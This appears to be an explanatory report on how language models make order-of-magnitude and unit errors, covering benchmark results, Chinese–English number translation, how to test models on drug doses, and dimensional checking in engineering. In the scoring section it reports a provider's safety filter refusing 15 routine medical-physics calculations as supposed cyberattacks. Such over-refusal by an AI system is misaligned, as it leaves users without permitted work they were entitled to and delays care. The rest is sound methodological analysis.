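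The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two kinds of restatement. For scientific notation, it shows the original marking program's score and the score after a fixed correction to how that program read the answers.

| System | Smaller units | Scientific notation, original marking | Scientific notation, corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 99.8% | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, more compressed | 99.7% | 14.5% | 90.2% |
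| Qwen3.5 9B, less compressed | 99.9% | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.1% | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 69.9% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Four of the five systems handled smaller units well, but Mistral Small 4 did not. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Its answer to the carpenter's problem, "3630 meters", combined the number from its working with the unit from the question.

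The errors depended on the type of problem. Mistral Small 4 got 98% right when it had to add two volumes in smaller units, but only 44% when it had to multiply a length by a number of pieces, as with the boards. That second type and one other, which asked for a fraction of a container's capacity, produced 253 of the 265 power-of-ten errors. A tester who tried only the addition problems would have concluded that the model could handle units.

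Mistral Small 4's typical reply to a restated unit problem was also very short, at 11 tokens, which left little room to write out a conversion. The Qwen systems typically used 168 to 205 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B used 53 and did far better than Mistral Small 4. Atta-Duncan didn't vary the length of the answers, so short answers are only a plausible explanation for the errors. Token size is a less likely one. If Mistral Small 4 uses one token per digit like the rest of its family, losing a single token would not explain its 99 errors by a factor of 1,000.

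The low scores in the middle column come from the marking program, which accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, although the prompt didn't specify a form. When Atta-Duncan corrected for this, between 638 and 991 answers per system were re-marked from wrong to right. Most of the remaining shortfall for the two larger Qwen systems came from answers that hit the length limit before finishing.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics tests in other languages. Converting Bengali digits to 0–9 before marking raised the score of Google's Gemma 27B on the Bengali questions from 45.2% to 91.2%. A marking program can also misread "2.000", the German way of writing two thousand.

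Strict marking of the format can also pass a wrong answer, because "3630 meters" is in exactly the required form. Only a comparison with the correct value reveals the error. Comparing a model's answers to different restatements of the question doesn't require the correct value, but in Atta-Duncan's trial it mostly raised false alarms.

### Number words in other languages

Translating large numbers can require a conversion even when the quantity and its unit stay the same. English groups digits in threes, as thousands, millions and billions. Chinese groups them in fours, with *wan* for ten thousand and *yi* for a hundred million. Going from *yi* to billions moves the decimal point one place, and going from *wan* to millions moves it two. A mistake in the shift makes the number wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

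*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Chinese and English sentences from real business documents. Of ten types of number, large units were the hardest in both directions, with average scores of 82% into Chinese and 78% into English. Mistral 7B translated only 45% of large units correctly into Chinese, while the largest Qwen2 model translated 97% correctly. Larger models were not always more accurate, since GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1 70B in both directions.

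One sentence about a company's accounts shows the typical errors:

| Amount in Chinese | Correct English | Wrong translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 *yi* (revenue) | $100 billion | $10 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| 5,000 *wan* (net profit) | $50 million | $500 million (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 72B) |
| 3,500 *yi* (assets) | $350 billion | $35 billion (Tower 7B, Llama 3.1 8B); $3.5 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) |
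| 134 *yi* (cash) | $13.4 billion | $1.34 billion (Tower 7B); $3.4 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) |

All five language models made at least one mistake, and seven of the eight wrong amounts were off by exactly a factor of ten. Google Translate got the four amounts right but dropped "net profit", so its version has revenue both exceeding $100 billion and "reaching $50 million".

Giving the model the conversion rule helped only a little in most cases. When the prompt included the rule that a billion is 10 *yi*, Llama 3.1 8B changed its translation of the revenue from $10 billion, which was ten times too low, to $1 trillion, which was ten times too high. When Tang and colleagues asked it to work step by step, it wrote the correct figure, "50,000,000 USD", and then the incorrect "5 million USD" on the same line. Ordinary conversion software worked better than either prompt.

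*NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, also shows that step-by-step reasoning does not always help. Asking the ChatGPT of the time to reason in steps raised its score on English unit conversions from 48% to 77%, but lowered its score on turning English number words into digits from 100% to 68%. The same model wrote numbers out correctly 98% of the time in English but only 68% of the time in Chinese.

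A lost scale word can be hard to diagnose from the answer alone. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions from documents, gives the example of a model reporting 5,439 litres of water instead of 5,439,000, and attributes the error to confusing "million liters" with "liters". But dropping "million" from 5.439 million would leave 5.439, so a lost "thousand" or a misread decimal point fits the thousandfold error better.

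Number errors now seem to be a smaller part of translation problems. In *Cultivar* (2026), a test of translation between Chinese and English, wrong names made up more than half of all recorded errors. Number errors were concentrated in texts about China and the United Kingdom.

### How much of this applies to the strongest models

Most of these failures come from small models, older models or models answering without written reasoning. The largest model in the quantity-comparison study had 32 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4 is from 2026 and has 119 billion parameters, but it uses only 6.5 billion of them for each token, and Atta-Duncan ran a compressed version with reasoning switched off. The Llama models in the translation example are from 2024.

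Larger and newer models do much better on comparable tasks. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the mixed-notation comparisons in the study by Yuchi and colleagues without a reasoning step. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that large models could convert most of the world's numeral scripts, while most small ones scored near zero. In *LastWords* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no errors when learning invented systems of number names, and its few apparent mistakes pointed to a bug in the test. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected by unit errors inserted into its working, whereas GPT-4o mini carried them forward.

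Engineering tests give similar results. For *EngTrace* (2025), three experts each read 137 wrong answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They attributed the mistake to units in only one of the 411 readings and to calculation in 261. "Calculation" could include a misplaced decimal point, so this is stronger evidence about units than about magnitude errors in general. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, found that GPT-5.2 lost more marks for choosing the wrong formula than for arithmetic mistakes.

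*Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes errors on elementary number tasks as routine across the leading models. That is fair for long calculations done without reasoning or software. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) graded multiplication answers to 15 significant digits, and GPT-5 scored 97.8% at maximum reasoning but 14.2% at minimum. A company that turns reasoning down to save money or time may therefore get much less accurate arithmetic from the same model.

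Nusrat's tests showed that rare slips also remain in ordinary-sized numbers. A model can also read a value correctly and still end up with a huge error if it's unclear whether the model or other software should convert the value. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads physics results from published graphs. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers wanted. Because either the model or the software could take the square root, it could be taken twice or not at all, and the result was wrong by about eight powers of ten. After the designers gave the conversion to the software alone, the error for the same graph fell to 0.04 of a power of ten, or about 10%.

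## Testing a model on drug doses before it is used

The strongest models seldom make order-of-magnitude errors, so a hospital that tests one on a few dozen doses will learn little about its safety. A useful test concentrates on cases that tend to produce large errors and records the size of each error. It also needs far more cases than most studies of models and drug doses have used.

### Choosing the cases

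The test cases should match the work the model will do, because an overall score can hide a weakness in one task. In Nusrat's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 93.7% of the calculations right. But for treatments in which the machine turns around a fixed point in the patient, it left out the same distance correction in 19 of 20 cases, with errors between 3% and 6.5%. A model that made a tenfold error just as consistently on one task could still have a high overall score.

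A hospital could collect dose questions from its wards and turn each into a template. A program would then fill in different patients and calculate the correct doses. The weights should range from a newborn of 600 grams to an adult of 150 kg or more. Doses for tiny patients often have zeros after the decimal point, which makes mistakes easy. Many per-kilogram doses are capped for heavy patients, so the answer key has to state whether a maximum applies. The program should also give weights in grams, kilograms and pounds, and express doses per kilogram, per day and per minute.

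An infusion combines several of these difficulties. Suppose a 3.2 kg newborn needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute, from a syringe that contains 1.6 mg per millilitre. (These figures are for illustration and not for treatment.) The pump needs a rate in millilitres per hour:

3.2 kg × 5 micrograms/kg/min × 60 min/h = 960 micrograms/h = 0.96 mg/h

0.96 mg/h ÷ 1.6 mg/mL = 0.6 mL/h

| Mistake | Answer | Log error |
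|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 mL/h | 0 |
| Decimal slip upwards | 6 mL/h | +1.00 |
| Micrograms taken as milligrams | 600 mL/h | +3.00 |
| Weight of 3,200 g entered as kilograms | 600 mL/h | +3.00 |
| Rate per minute reported as rate per hour | 0.01 mL/h | −1.78 |
| "Per kilogram" ignored | 0.19 mL/h | −0.51 |

Two of these mistakes give the same 600 mL/h. To tell them apart, the tester can ask the question again with the weight in kilograms. If the answer is now right, the model had probably mishandled the weight. For each of the 97 mistakes on his list, Nusrat wrote a small function that calculates the wrong answer the mistake would produce. He used these functions to label the models' errors, but when he checked the labels against the models' written working, some were wrong.

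A few test cases, like the digoxin entry without a unit, should leave out information the model needs, to test whether it asks for it.

The answer key also needs to be tested. Nusrat had a second program solve 60,000 generated items from the printed questions alone, and its answers matched the first program's almost exactly. This check also exposed five questions that allowed more than one defensible method. But an AI coding assistant had written both programs from the same specification, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in the specification. After the models had run, Nusrat read the official report on radiation shielding and found that his questions departed from it on one point and left another unspecified. His grader had marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, but four of those answers followed the report. A hospital should have a pharmacist work through a sample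 of cases directly from the published dosing guide before testing any model on them.

The right answers must also vary enough that a model can't do well by repeating one number. In the hardest group of Nusrat's beam-calibration questions, the right answers varied so little that answering every question with the same number would pass 29% of them. A dose test in which every child weighs about 10 kg would have the same flaw.

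### Scoring the answers

The grading program should read the value and unit, convert the value to the answer key's unit, and calculate the log error. Before using his grader, Nusrat checked that it accepted the right value in equivalent units (in all 7,334 tests) and rejected it in incompatible units (in all 8,234). A pilot on four models still revealed three faults in how the grader read answers.

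It is worth counting exact power-of-ten misses separately from other magnitude errors, because they point to decimal places and metric prefixes, while the rest more often come from a wrong basis or a wrong formula. One workable rule is:

k = the log error rounded to the nearest whole number

r = answer ÷ (true value × 10ᵏ)

An answer is an exact power-of-ten miss if k is not zero and r lies between 0.95 and 1.05. In the infusion example, 6 mL/h meets this rule because k is 1 and r is 1. For 0.01 mL/h, k is −2 and r is 1.67, so it counts only as a magnitude error. If log errors were spread evenly, about 4% would meet the rule by chance, so chance alone could explain a handful of exact misses among a hundred large errors. Atta-Duncan's 265 out of 301 is far more than chance would produce.

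Some responses contain no number to score. The provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 300 calculations that Nusrat sent to Claude Fable 5.1, apparently because it misclassified routine medical physics as a cyberattack, and another 11 responses stopped before giving an answer. The model scored 90.0% when these 26 cases were counted as failures and 98.5% when they were excluded. A hospital needs both figures because a missing answer delays treatment but does not mislead anyone about the dose.

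If the model gives advice in prose, a person or another model may have to grade it, and either can miss a wrong dose. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for planting one harmful dose or timing error in a health answer to test whether graders notice. A hospital can plant tenfold errors in the same way and count how many its grader catches before trusting the grader with real results.

### How many cases are enough

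Suppose a model makes magnitude errors at a rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n answers in a row without such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For short runs, the approximation is slightly too high, so the first two rows of this table use the exact formula.

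| Answers without a magnitude error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In a hospital where a model calculates 200 doses a day, an error rate of 1% means two order-of-magnitude errors a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one every 50 days. A test with 300 correct answers and no errors cannot rule out the 1% rate. In Nusrat's test, GPT-6 Astra answered all 300 calculations correctly, and he gives its accuracy as 98.8–100%. This two-sided interval allows an error rate of up to 1.2%, rather than the 1% a one-sided interval would give, because it leaves a 2.5% chance at each end.

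If errors appear, the bound rises. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so one error in 30,000 answers rules out only rates above about 1 in 6,300. Nusrat's three decimal slips in 2,100 answers are compatible with a true rate between 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 240.

That range is an average over all the tasks. The three slips were all in beam calibration, on questions of medium difficulty, which take several steps and at least one unit conversion. The four best models gave 70 answers to those questions, so the rate of slips on them was about one in 23, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%. According to the article's totals, Claude Opus 5.5 made two of the slips and GPT-6.1 Sol made one.

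A tester should therefore include more test cases for tasks where slips are likely, then weight the results by how often each task comes up in practice. If such calibrations made up 1% of a department's questions and the other tasks never produced a slip, the overall slip rate would be about 1 in 2,300.

The formula also assumes independent trials, and repeating a question does not provide them. Five of the models took Nusrat's whole test twice, and they failed 51–90% of the previously failed items again. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that a set of repeated questions is worth is:

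effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of answers, m is the number of times the tester asks each question, and ρ runs from 0, if repeated answers are unrelated, to 1, if they are always right or wrong together. If a tester asks 300 questions 100 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 answers give only as much information as about 594 independent ones. If none of the answers contained an error, the tester could then rule out only error rates above 0.5%. Thousands of cases generated from one template for one drug have the same problem, so the test needs many drugs and many kinds of question.

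Collecting a model's answers is cheap. Nusrat's run of 1,200 items cost $5.50 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $22.47 for Claude Opus 5.5, so 30,000 similar items would cost about $140 and $560. Writing realistic cases and checking the answer key will probably cost much more.

### What MedCalc-Bench measures

Nusrat's questions supply every measurement, but on a ward a model may first have to find the weight or a blood result in the patient's notes. MedCalc-Bench tests this with just over 1,000 cases, each a short patient note with a question. The cases are based on 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that clinicians use, and include estimating kidney function and body mass index. The model has to choose the formula, find the values in the note and do the calculation. The benchmark marks only the final answer and allows an error of up to 5% either way.

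Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and regraded the rest step by step. A second model judged whether each answer used the right formula, took the right values from the note, did the arithmetic correctly and reached the right result. An answer had to pass all four checks. This regrading cut the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of the fall may come from rounding, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the margin for arithmetic, requiring an answer given to two decimal places to be within 0.005.

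Both scores help show whether a model can do clinical calculations, but they don't give a rate of tenfold errors because they don't record how far off a wrong answer is. The stepwise failures also include right answers with faulty working. Some questions involve adding up points to get a risk score, where a decimal slip is hardly possible.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type, but the types do not show how large the mistakes were. "Unit conversion error" includes both pounds entered as kilograms, a factor of 2.2, and milligrams entered as grams, a factor of a thousand. Re-marking the saved answers by log error would supply the missing figure without running the models again. Nusrat has published the relative error of each response to his test, so anyone can look for large errors among the eight weaker models.

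### Studies of models and drug doses

For *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin and colleagues (2025) gave the same nine calculations to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.0 and the small model Llama 3 8B between June and August 2024. The nurses averaged 93%, ChatGPT and Claude scored 100%, and Llama scored 66%. The researchers concluded that the two top models showed "perfect accuracy", but a model that gets a quarter of such calculations wrong would still have a 7.5% chance of answering all nine correctly.

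The speed comparison is also weak. The models took between 16 and 75 seconds and the nurses averaged 27 minutes, but the standard deviation for the nurses was 2 hours 20 minutes, probably because some of them left the survey open while doing something else.

Opioid conversion, replacing one opioid with an equivalent dose of another, is harder because the model needs the right conversion factor as well as correct arithmetic. *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion* (Marton, Corpman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on fictional patients and on randomly chosen doses. An answer counted as tightly accurate if it was 0.85–1.15 times the expected dose, and as broadly accurate if it was 0.6–1.7 times. The broad band corresponds to log errors from −0.22 to +0.23.

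Without reference material in the prompt, the models generally did poorly by the tight standard. Each model tended to use a similar wrong ratio every time for a given pair of opioids, so asking it again would not have exposed the mistake. When Marton and colleagues described the same patient in four different ways, the wording accounted for 76% of the variation in the answers. A dose test should therefore word each case in several ways. When the prompt included reference tables and explanations of units, more than half of the models put a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions within the tight band. This suggests that wrong conversion factors caused many of the errors. The bands do not show how often the models made tenfold errors, because an answer outside 0.6–1.7 may be wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

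Other researchers have tested products that clinicians already use. The maker of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool, claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues, who found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing advice for a heart medicine. The school calls one dose "dangerously high", but the error may be less than tenfold, because even doubling the dose of some heart drugs is dangerous. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by Wisconsin health librarians, the study combined a review of earlier research with specific drug questions. Questions chosen this way can show that a tool makes a certain mistake, but not how often it does so.

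The same tool, OpenEvidence, did well in a different test. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that Surbaugh and colleagues asked four AI tools about long-acting antipsychotic injections, including what to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate, with one wrong answer, and ChatGPT was 40% accurate. One wrong answer at 95% accuracy implies 20 questions, and one error in 20 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Most of the inaccuracies concerned missed doses, where a wrong answer may be about timing as much as quantity.

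In October 2026 Doximity, a clinical AI company, released a comparison in which its own dose-verification tool outperformed general-purpose models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's view that those models are rife with errors. Doximity has an obvious interest in this result, so the comparison is poor evidence of how often any of the models fails, but it gives a hospital a reason to run its own test.

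Independent rankings can also be disputed. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE ran 1,100 clinical cases through several systems for a test named NOHARM, and Doximity's product came first. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed the score and objected to "re-tests" for systems "with perfect memories" (Fortune, 2026). Nusrat's program can generate fresh cases for every attempt, which would largely meet that objection.

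NOHARM also found that 76.6% of the harmful errors across all the systems were omissions, which a test of numbers leaves out. If a system fails to mention a necessary drug, for example, there is no dose from which to calculate a log error.

Broader tests of prescribing record harm but don't separate dose-size errors from other errors. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), seven clinicians reviewed treatment plans that four models had written in 2023 for seven intensive-care patients. The reviewers reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's plans and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude 2's. They often disagreed, and the eight reviews that reported such a recommendation in GPT-4's plans covered only three patients. These recommendations could include the wrong drug at an ordinary dose.

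*RxEval* (2026) tested 16 newer models on choosing medication. In its examples of errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model either overlooked something in the record, such as an allergy, or failed to draw a necessary conclusion, such as that blood results showed poor kidney function. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) deals with over-the-counter medicines, where the decision may be whether to take any more at all.

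For some drugs, a tenfold threshold is far too lenient. *Don't stop the heart*, which tests models on potassium, warns that even small dosing errors can cause fatal heart rhythms. It also criticises an earlier benchmark for testing potassium doses with a single rule, when the decisions doctors face are much more complex. For a drug like this, a hospital should treat errors well below tenfold as dangerous.

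### A rate to compare with the human one

None of these scores is a rate of tenfold drug-dose errors that a hospital could compare with a human rate. Nusrat's count of decimal slips comes closest, but it covers radiation, and no practising physicist has yet answered the same questions. Nusrat plans to have physicists answer a sample of them. The hospital figures count only reported incidents.

Levin and colleagues asked nurses and models the same questions, which is the right design for a comparison. Scoring the answers by log error would be simple, but the study is too small to measure how often nurses make tenfold errors. The 101 nurses gave about 900 answers in total, so if nurses make a tenfold error in one calculation out of 1,000, we would expect about one among those answers.

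Comparing two rare rates takes many more answers than measuring one. Suppose the nurses' rate is 1 in 1,000 and the model's is twice that. A study would need about 23,500 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A model can easily supply that many, but each of the 101 nurses would have to answer 233 questions. If the cases were harder, so that nurses made tenfold errors 1% of the time and the model 2%, about 2,300 answers from each side would be enough, or 23 per nurse.

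## Checking units and dimensions in engineering calculations

An engineer can sometimes catch a model's wrong answer by checking units and dimensions, even without knowing the right answer. If a calculation of a length comes out in kilograms, it contains a mistake, whatever the number. Testing the model gives an estimate of how often it is wrong, but doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

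### The check step by step

The check represents each dimension as a list of exponents. In mechanics, three base dimensions are enough: mass, length and time, in that order. Speed is length divided by time, so its list is (0, 1, −1). Force is mass times acceleration, which gives (1, 1, −2). *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), on a units library for a program that checks proofs, defines dimensions in this way. The whole procedure has five steps:

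1. Write each quantity as a number with a unit, and list the exponents of its dimension.
2. Where the formula multiplies two quantities, add their lists. Where it divides, subtract them. For a power, multiply the list by that power, so a square root halves every exponent.
3. Where the formula adds, subtracts or equates two quantities, stop if their lists differ. Stop also if it takes the exponential or logarithm of anything but a pure number, whose exponents are all zero.
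4. Convert every number to one system of units, such as metres, kilograms and seconds, and calculate the result.
5. Compare the result's list with the list for the unit the question asks for. If they match, convert the result to that unit.

Comparing the lists tests the formula but not the numbers. A power of ten can be lost in the conversions in steps 4 and 5.

### A loaded beam

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end, like a diving board. A load P on the free end pushes the tip down by a distance δ:

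δ = PL³ ÷ (3EI)

L is the beam's length and E is the stiffness of the material. I, the second moment of area, describes how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and engineers measure it in units of length to the fourth power. Suppose P is 2 kN, L is 1.5 m, E is 200 GPa (typical of steel) and I is 800 cm⁴. The exponents are:

PL³: (1, 1, −2) + (0, 3, 0) = (1, 4, −2)

EI: (1, −1, −2) + (0, 4, 0) = (1, 3, −2)

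PL³ ÷ EI: (0, 1, 0), a length

The 3 is a pure number, so it adds nothing to the list. In newtons and metres, the calculation is:

δ = (2,000 × 3.375) ÷ (3 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.0014 m = 1.4 mm

Someone who writes L² instead of L³ gets 0.00094. Read as metres, that is 0.94 mm, which is only a third too low and looks reasonable. The dimension check catches the mistake because the exponents cancel to (0, 0, 0), a pure number, when the answer should be a length. It would catch the mistake whatever the size of the numerical error.

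A calculation can pass a dimensional check and still be wrong by a factor of 100. For example, a centimetre is 10⁻² m, so 1 cm⁴ is 10⁻⁸ m⁴. If someone converts a beam's second moment of area from cm⁴ using 10⁻⁶, the factor for cubic centimetres, the beam appears to be a hundred times stiffer than it is. The calculated deflection is then 0.014 mm instead of 1.4 mm, but the check misses the error because the result is still a length. Software that works out the conversion factor from the unit prevents this mistake.

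| Mistake | Deflection | Compared with 1.4 mm | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L² instead of L³ | 0.00094, no unit | A third too low if read as metres | Dimension check |
| 1 cm⁴ taken as 10⁻⁶ m⁴ | 0.014 mm | 100 times too small | Automatic conversion |
| 1 GPa taken as 10⁶ Pa | 1.4 m | 1,000 times too large | Automatic conversion |
| Length typed as 15 m | 1.4 m | 1,000 times too large | Neither |
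| 800 cm⁴ copied as 800 mm⁴ | 14 m | 10,000 times too large | Neither |
| 48 instead of 3, from the formula for a beam supported at both ends | 0.088 mm | 16 times too small | Neither |

A calculated deflection of 14 m is obviously wrong for a beam 1.5 m long. An incorrect result of 0.088 mm is more dangerous because a stiff beam might bend that little.

### Errors that leave the dimension right

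A dimension check does not catch unit relabelling, the most common large error in Atta-Duncan's trial. The wrong total for the carpenter's boards, for example, was still a length. To catch this error, software has to repeat the calculation with the units attached, multiplying 11 by 330 cm to get 3,630 cm and then converting that to 36.3 m.

Decimal slips pass for the same reason. The dalteparin order for 15,000 units had the same kind of unit as the correct 1,500.

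Checking dimensions also can't detect a wrong pure number, such as a missing factor of 4π. Hofmann and colleagues therefore describe matching dimensions as necessary but not sufficient. Their formula for sunlight divides the Sun's power by 4πr², the area of a sphere around it. Leaving out the 4π gives about 17,800 watts per square metre instead of 1,400, an order-of-magnitude error that leaves the units correct. Their comparison with a toaster would expose the error, but they treat checking size as a separate strategy.

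Angles cause similar trouble because degrees and radians are both pure numbers. Hofmann and colleagues give another example, a 5 kg street light hanging from two cables, each at 75° to the vertical. The pull on each cable is about 95 newtons. Most programming languages expect angles in radians, so a program that passes 75 to the cosine function gets 27 newtons. Someone relying on that result could buy cables that are far too weak.

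Some different quantities share a dimension. Grays measure the radiation energy that tissue absorbs, and sieverts weight that energy by how harmful the radiation is. Both are joules per kilogram, but a dose of 1 gray from alpha particles is 20 sieverts.

For drug doses, the check catches some errors but misses others. In the infant paracetamol example, it would catch "120 mg" turning into "120 mL", because a mass is not a volume. It would also catch someone forgetting to multiply by the infant's weight, because 15 mg/kg is a mass divided by a mass, not a mass. If the reference book's daily total carries its full unit, mg/kg per day, the check would also catch someone giving the whole amount as one dose. But it would have missed the San Francisco overdose, because multiplying a dose per kilogram by the boy's weight gives a mass, even though the doctor meant a total dose.

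### Languages and libraries that carry units

F#, a programming language from Microsoft, lets programmers attach a unit to each number. The compiler rejects any line that adds metres to seconds. After checking the units, it discards them, so they don't slow the finished program.

F# does not convert centimetres to metres automatically, however. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) notes that programmers write each conversion factor themselves, as a number with units. If a programmer enters 10⁻⁶ m⁴/cm⁴ for the beam, the units match and the compiler accepts the hundredfold error. It is safer to define only the basic factor, 0.01 m/cm, and build the others from it. If the programmer then multiplies 800 cm⁴ by that factor three times instead of four, the result has units of cm·m³, and the compiler rejects it.

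Python libraries such as Pint store each number with its unit while the program runs, and they include a list of known units. If a programmer converts 800 cm⁴ to m⁴, Pint applies the factor of 10⁻⁸. If a program adds metres to feet, Pint converts one of them automatically. This protection ends wherever a programmer extracts the bare number, for example to pass it to another library or write it to a file.

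Allen's own small experimental language is stricter. It rejects the sum of metres and feet until the programmer writes a conversion, and it allows conversions only between units of the same dimension. This takes more typing, but a reviewer can see every place where a number changes scale. The language also requires units inside an exponential to cancel fully. Multiplying an absorption rate per centimetre by a thickness in millimetres leaves mm/cm, which has no dimension and passes an ordinary dimension check. Allen's rule makes the programmer convert the units, which supplies the missing factor of ten and prevents the 8,000-fold error described earlier for a sheet of shielding.

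A units library's stored conversion factors can also be wrong. Suppose someone defines a yard as 3 feet and a foot as 0.3048 metres, then mistypes a third definition that makes a yard 0.9 metres. The first two definitions make a yard 0.9144 metres, which conflicts with the third, so Allen's checker rejects the set. It catches the error only because the third definition is redundant. If the only definition of a foot were mistyped as 3.048 metres, the checker would miss the error because no other definition would contradict it.

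For some programs, Allen's software can also determine whether an error in a conversion factor would affect the answer. Converting a length to feet and back cancels the error, but a one-way conversion carries it into the answer. In the beam calculation, an error in the conversion factor for centimetres would be raised to the fourth power. Allen proved these guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so they are very reliable, but they cover only the conversions and not the numbers people enter.

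Ordinary software still contains many unit errors. Allen cites a scan that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. A units checker also found a line in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Attaching units to numbers inside a program does not help if the program then passes on only the numbers. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999. The spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the nudges and wrote them to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path.

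According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required the thruster data file to be in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' figures for the thruster firings were too small by a factor of 4.45. That is a log error of −0.65, too small to count as a magnitude error. But because of its lopsided solar panel, the spacecraft needed 10 to 14 times as many firings as the navigators expected, and the small errors added up over nine months.

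| When | Lowest altitude of the first pass around Mars |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculation after the loss, with the right units | 57 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |

In the spring and summer before the loss, staff noticed that the spacecraft's radio signal did not quite match their predictions, but they reported this only informally. One of three methods for estimating the path consistently put it closer to the planet than the other two did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The team could have made a fifth course correction but did not. Engineers found the unit error six days after the spacecraft disappeared.

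A dimension check would have passed the file, because pound-seconds and newton-seconds are both force multiplied by time. A units library might not have helped either, because the file contained numbers without units, and the program reading it would have taken newton-seconds from the specification. Writing the unit next to each number would have let the navigators' software convert it or reject it.

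Testing could also have caught the error. NASA (2009) concluded that the verification process had failed to confirm that the software met its requirements. A simple test would have been to run a thruster firing of known strength through both programs and compare the resulting change in speed with a hand calculation.

The San Francisco overdose had the same weak point, because the doctor typed a number and the software supplied the unit. When a language model fills in a form or passes a value to another program, the receiving program should reject any number without a unit.

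### Checking dimensions before computing

Most of these checks find a mistake after someone has made it. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that looks for physical laws in data and checks dimensions before it computes anything. A language model plans the analysis, and conventional software does the algebra.

In one case, the user asked in ordinary language about fluid flowing through a generator with a magnetic field across it. The request named six quantities: the duct width, the fluid's viscosity, density and electrical resistivity, the pressure gradient, and the magnetic field strength. The system checked their dimensions using a knowledge base of 247 physical quantities compiled from the literature, then solved for dimensionless combinations of the six. The quantities involve four independent dimensions (mass, length, time and electric current), so there are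 6 − 4 = 2 independent combinations.

Only then did the system fit the data, which came from 483 simulations. Resistivity and the magnetic field turned out to have almost no effect over the range tested, and the system arrived at a result equivalent to a known one. The speed of the flow depends on:

h³ρ(dp/dx) ÷ μ²

Here h is the width of the duct, ρ the density, dp/dx the pressure gradient and μ the viscosity. The exponents do cancel:

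(0, 3, 0) + (1, −3, 0) + (1, −2, −2) − (2, −2, −2) = (0, 0, 0)

The fitting step starts from dimensionless combinations, so it cannot return a law with mismatched dimensions, even when the fit is poor. This is better than letting a model write any formula and checking it afterwards. Cheng and colleagues recovered established laws in several of the ten systems they tried. However, if one column of the data were in centimetres and the rest in metres, the exponents would still cancel but the numbers would be wrong.

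### How engineering benchmarks score units

Three engineering benchmarks from 2026 score units or physical plausibility in different ways.

*TPS-CalcBench* gives full marks for a number within 1% of the right one and none if the error is 50% or more. It scores the unit separately, so answering "1.4 m" for the beam instead of "1.4 mm" could still earn full marks for the number. GPT-5.2 gave the right unit 87.6% of the time and MiniMax-M2.1 18.8%. Some of the failures may be answers with no unit.

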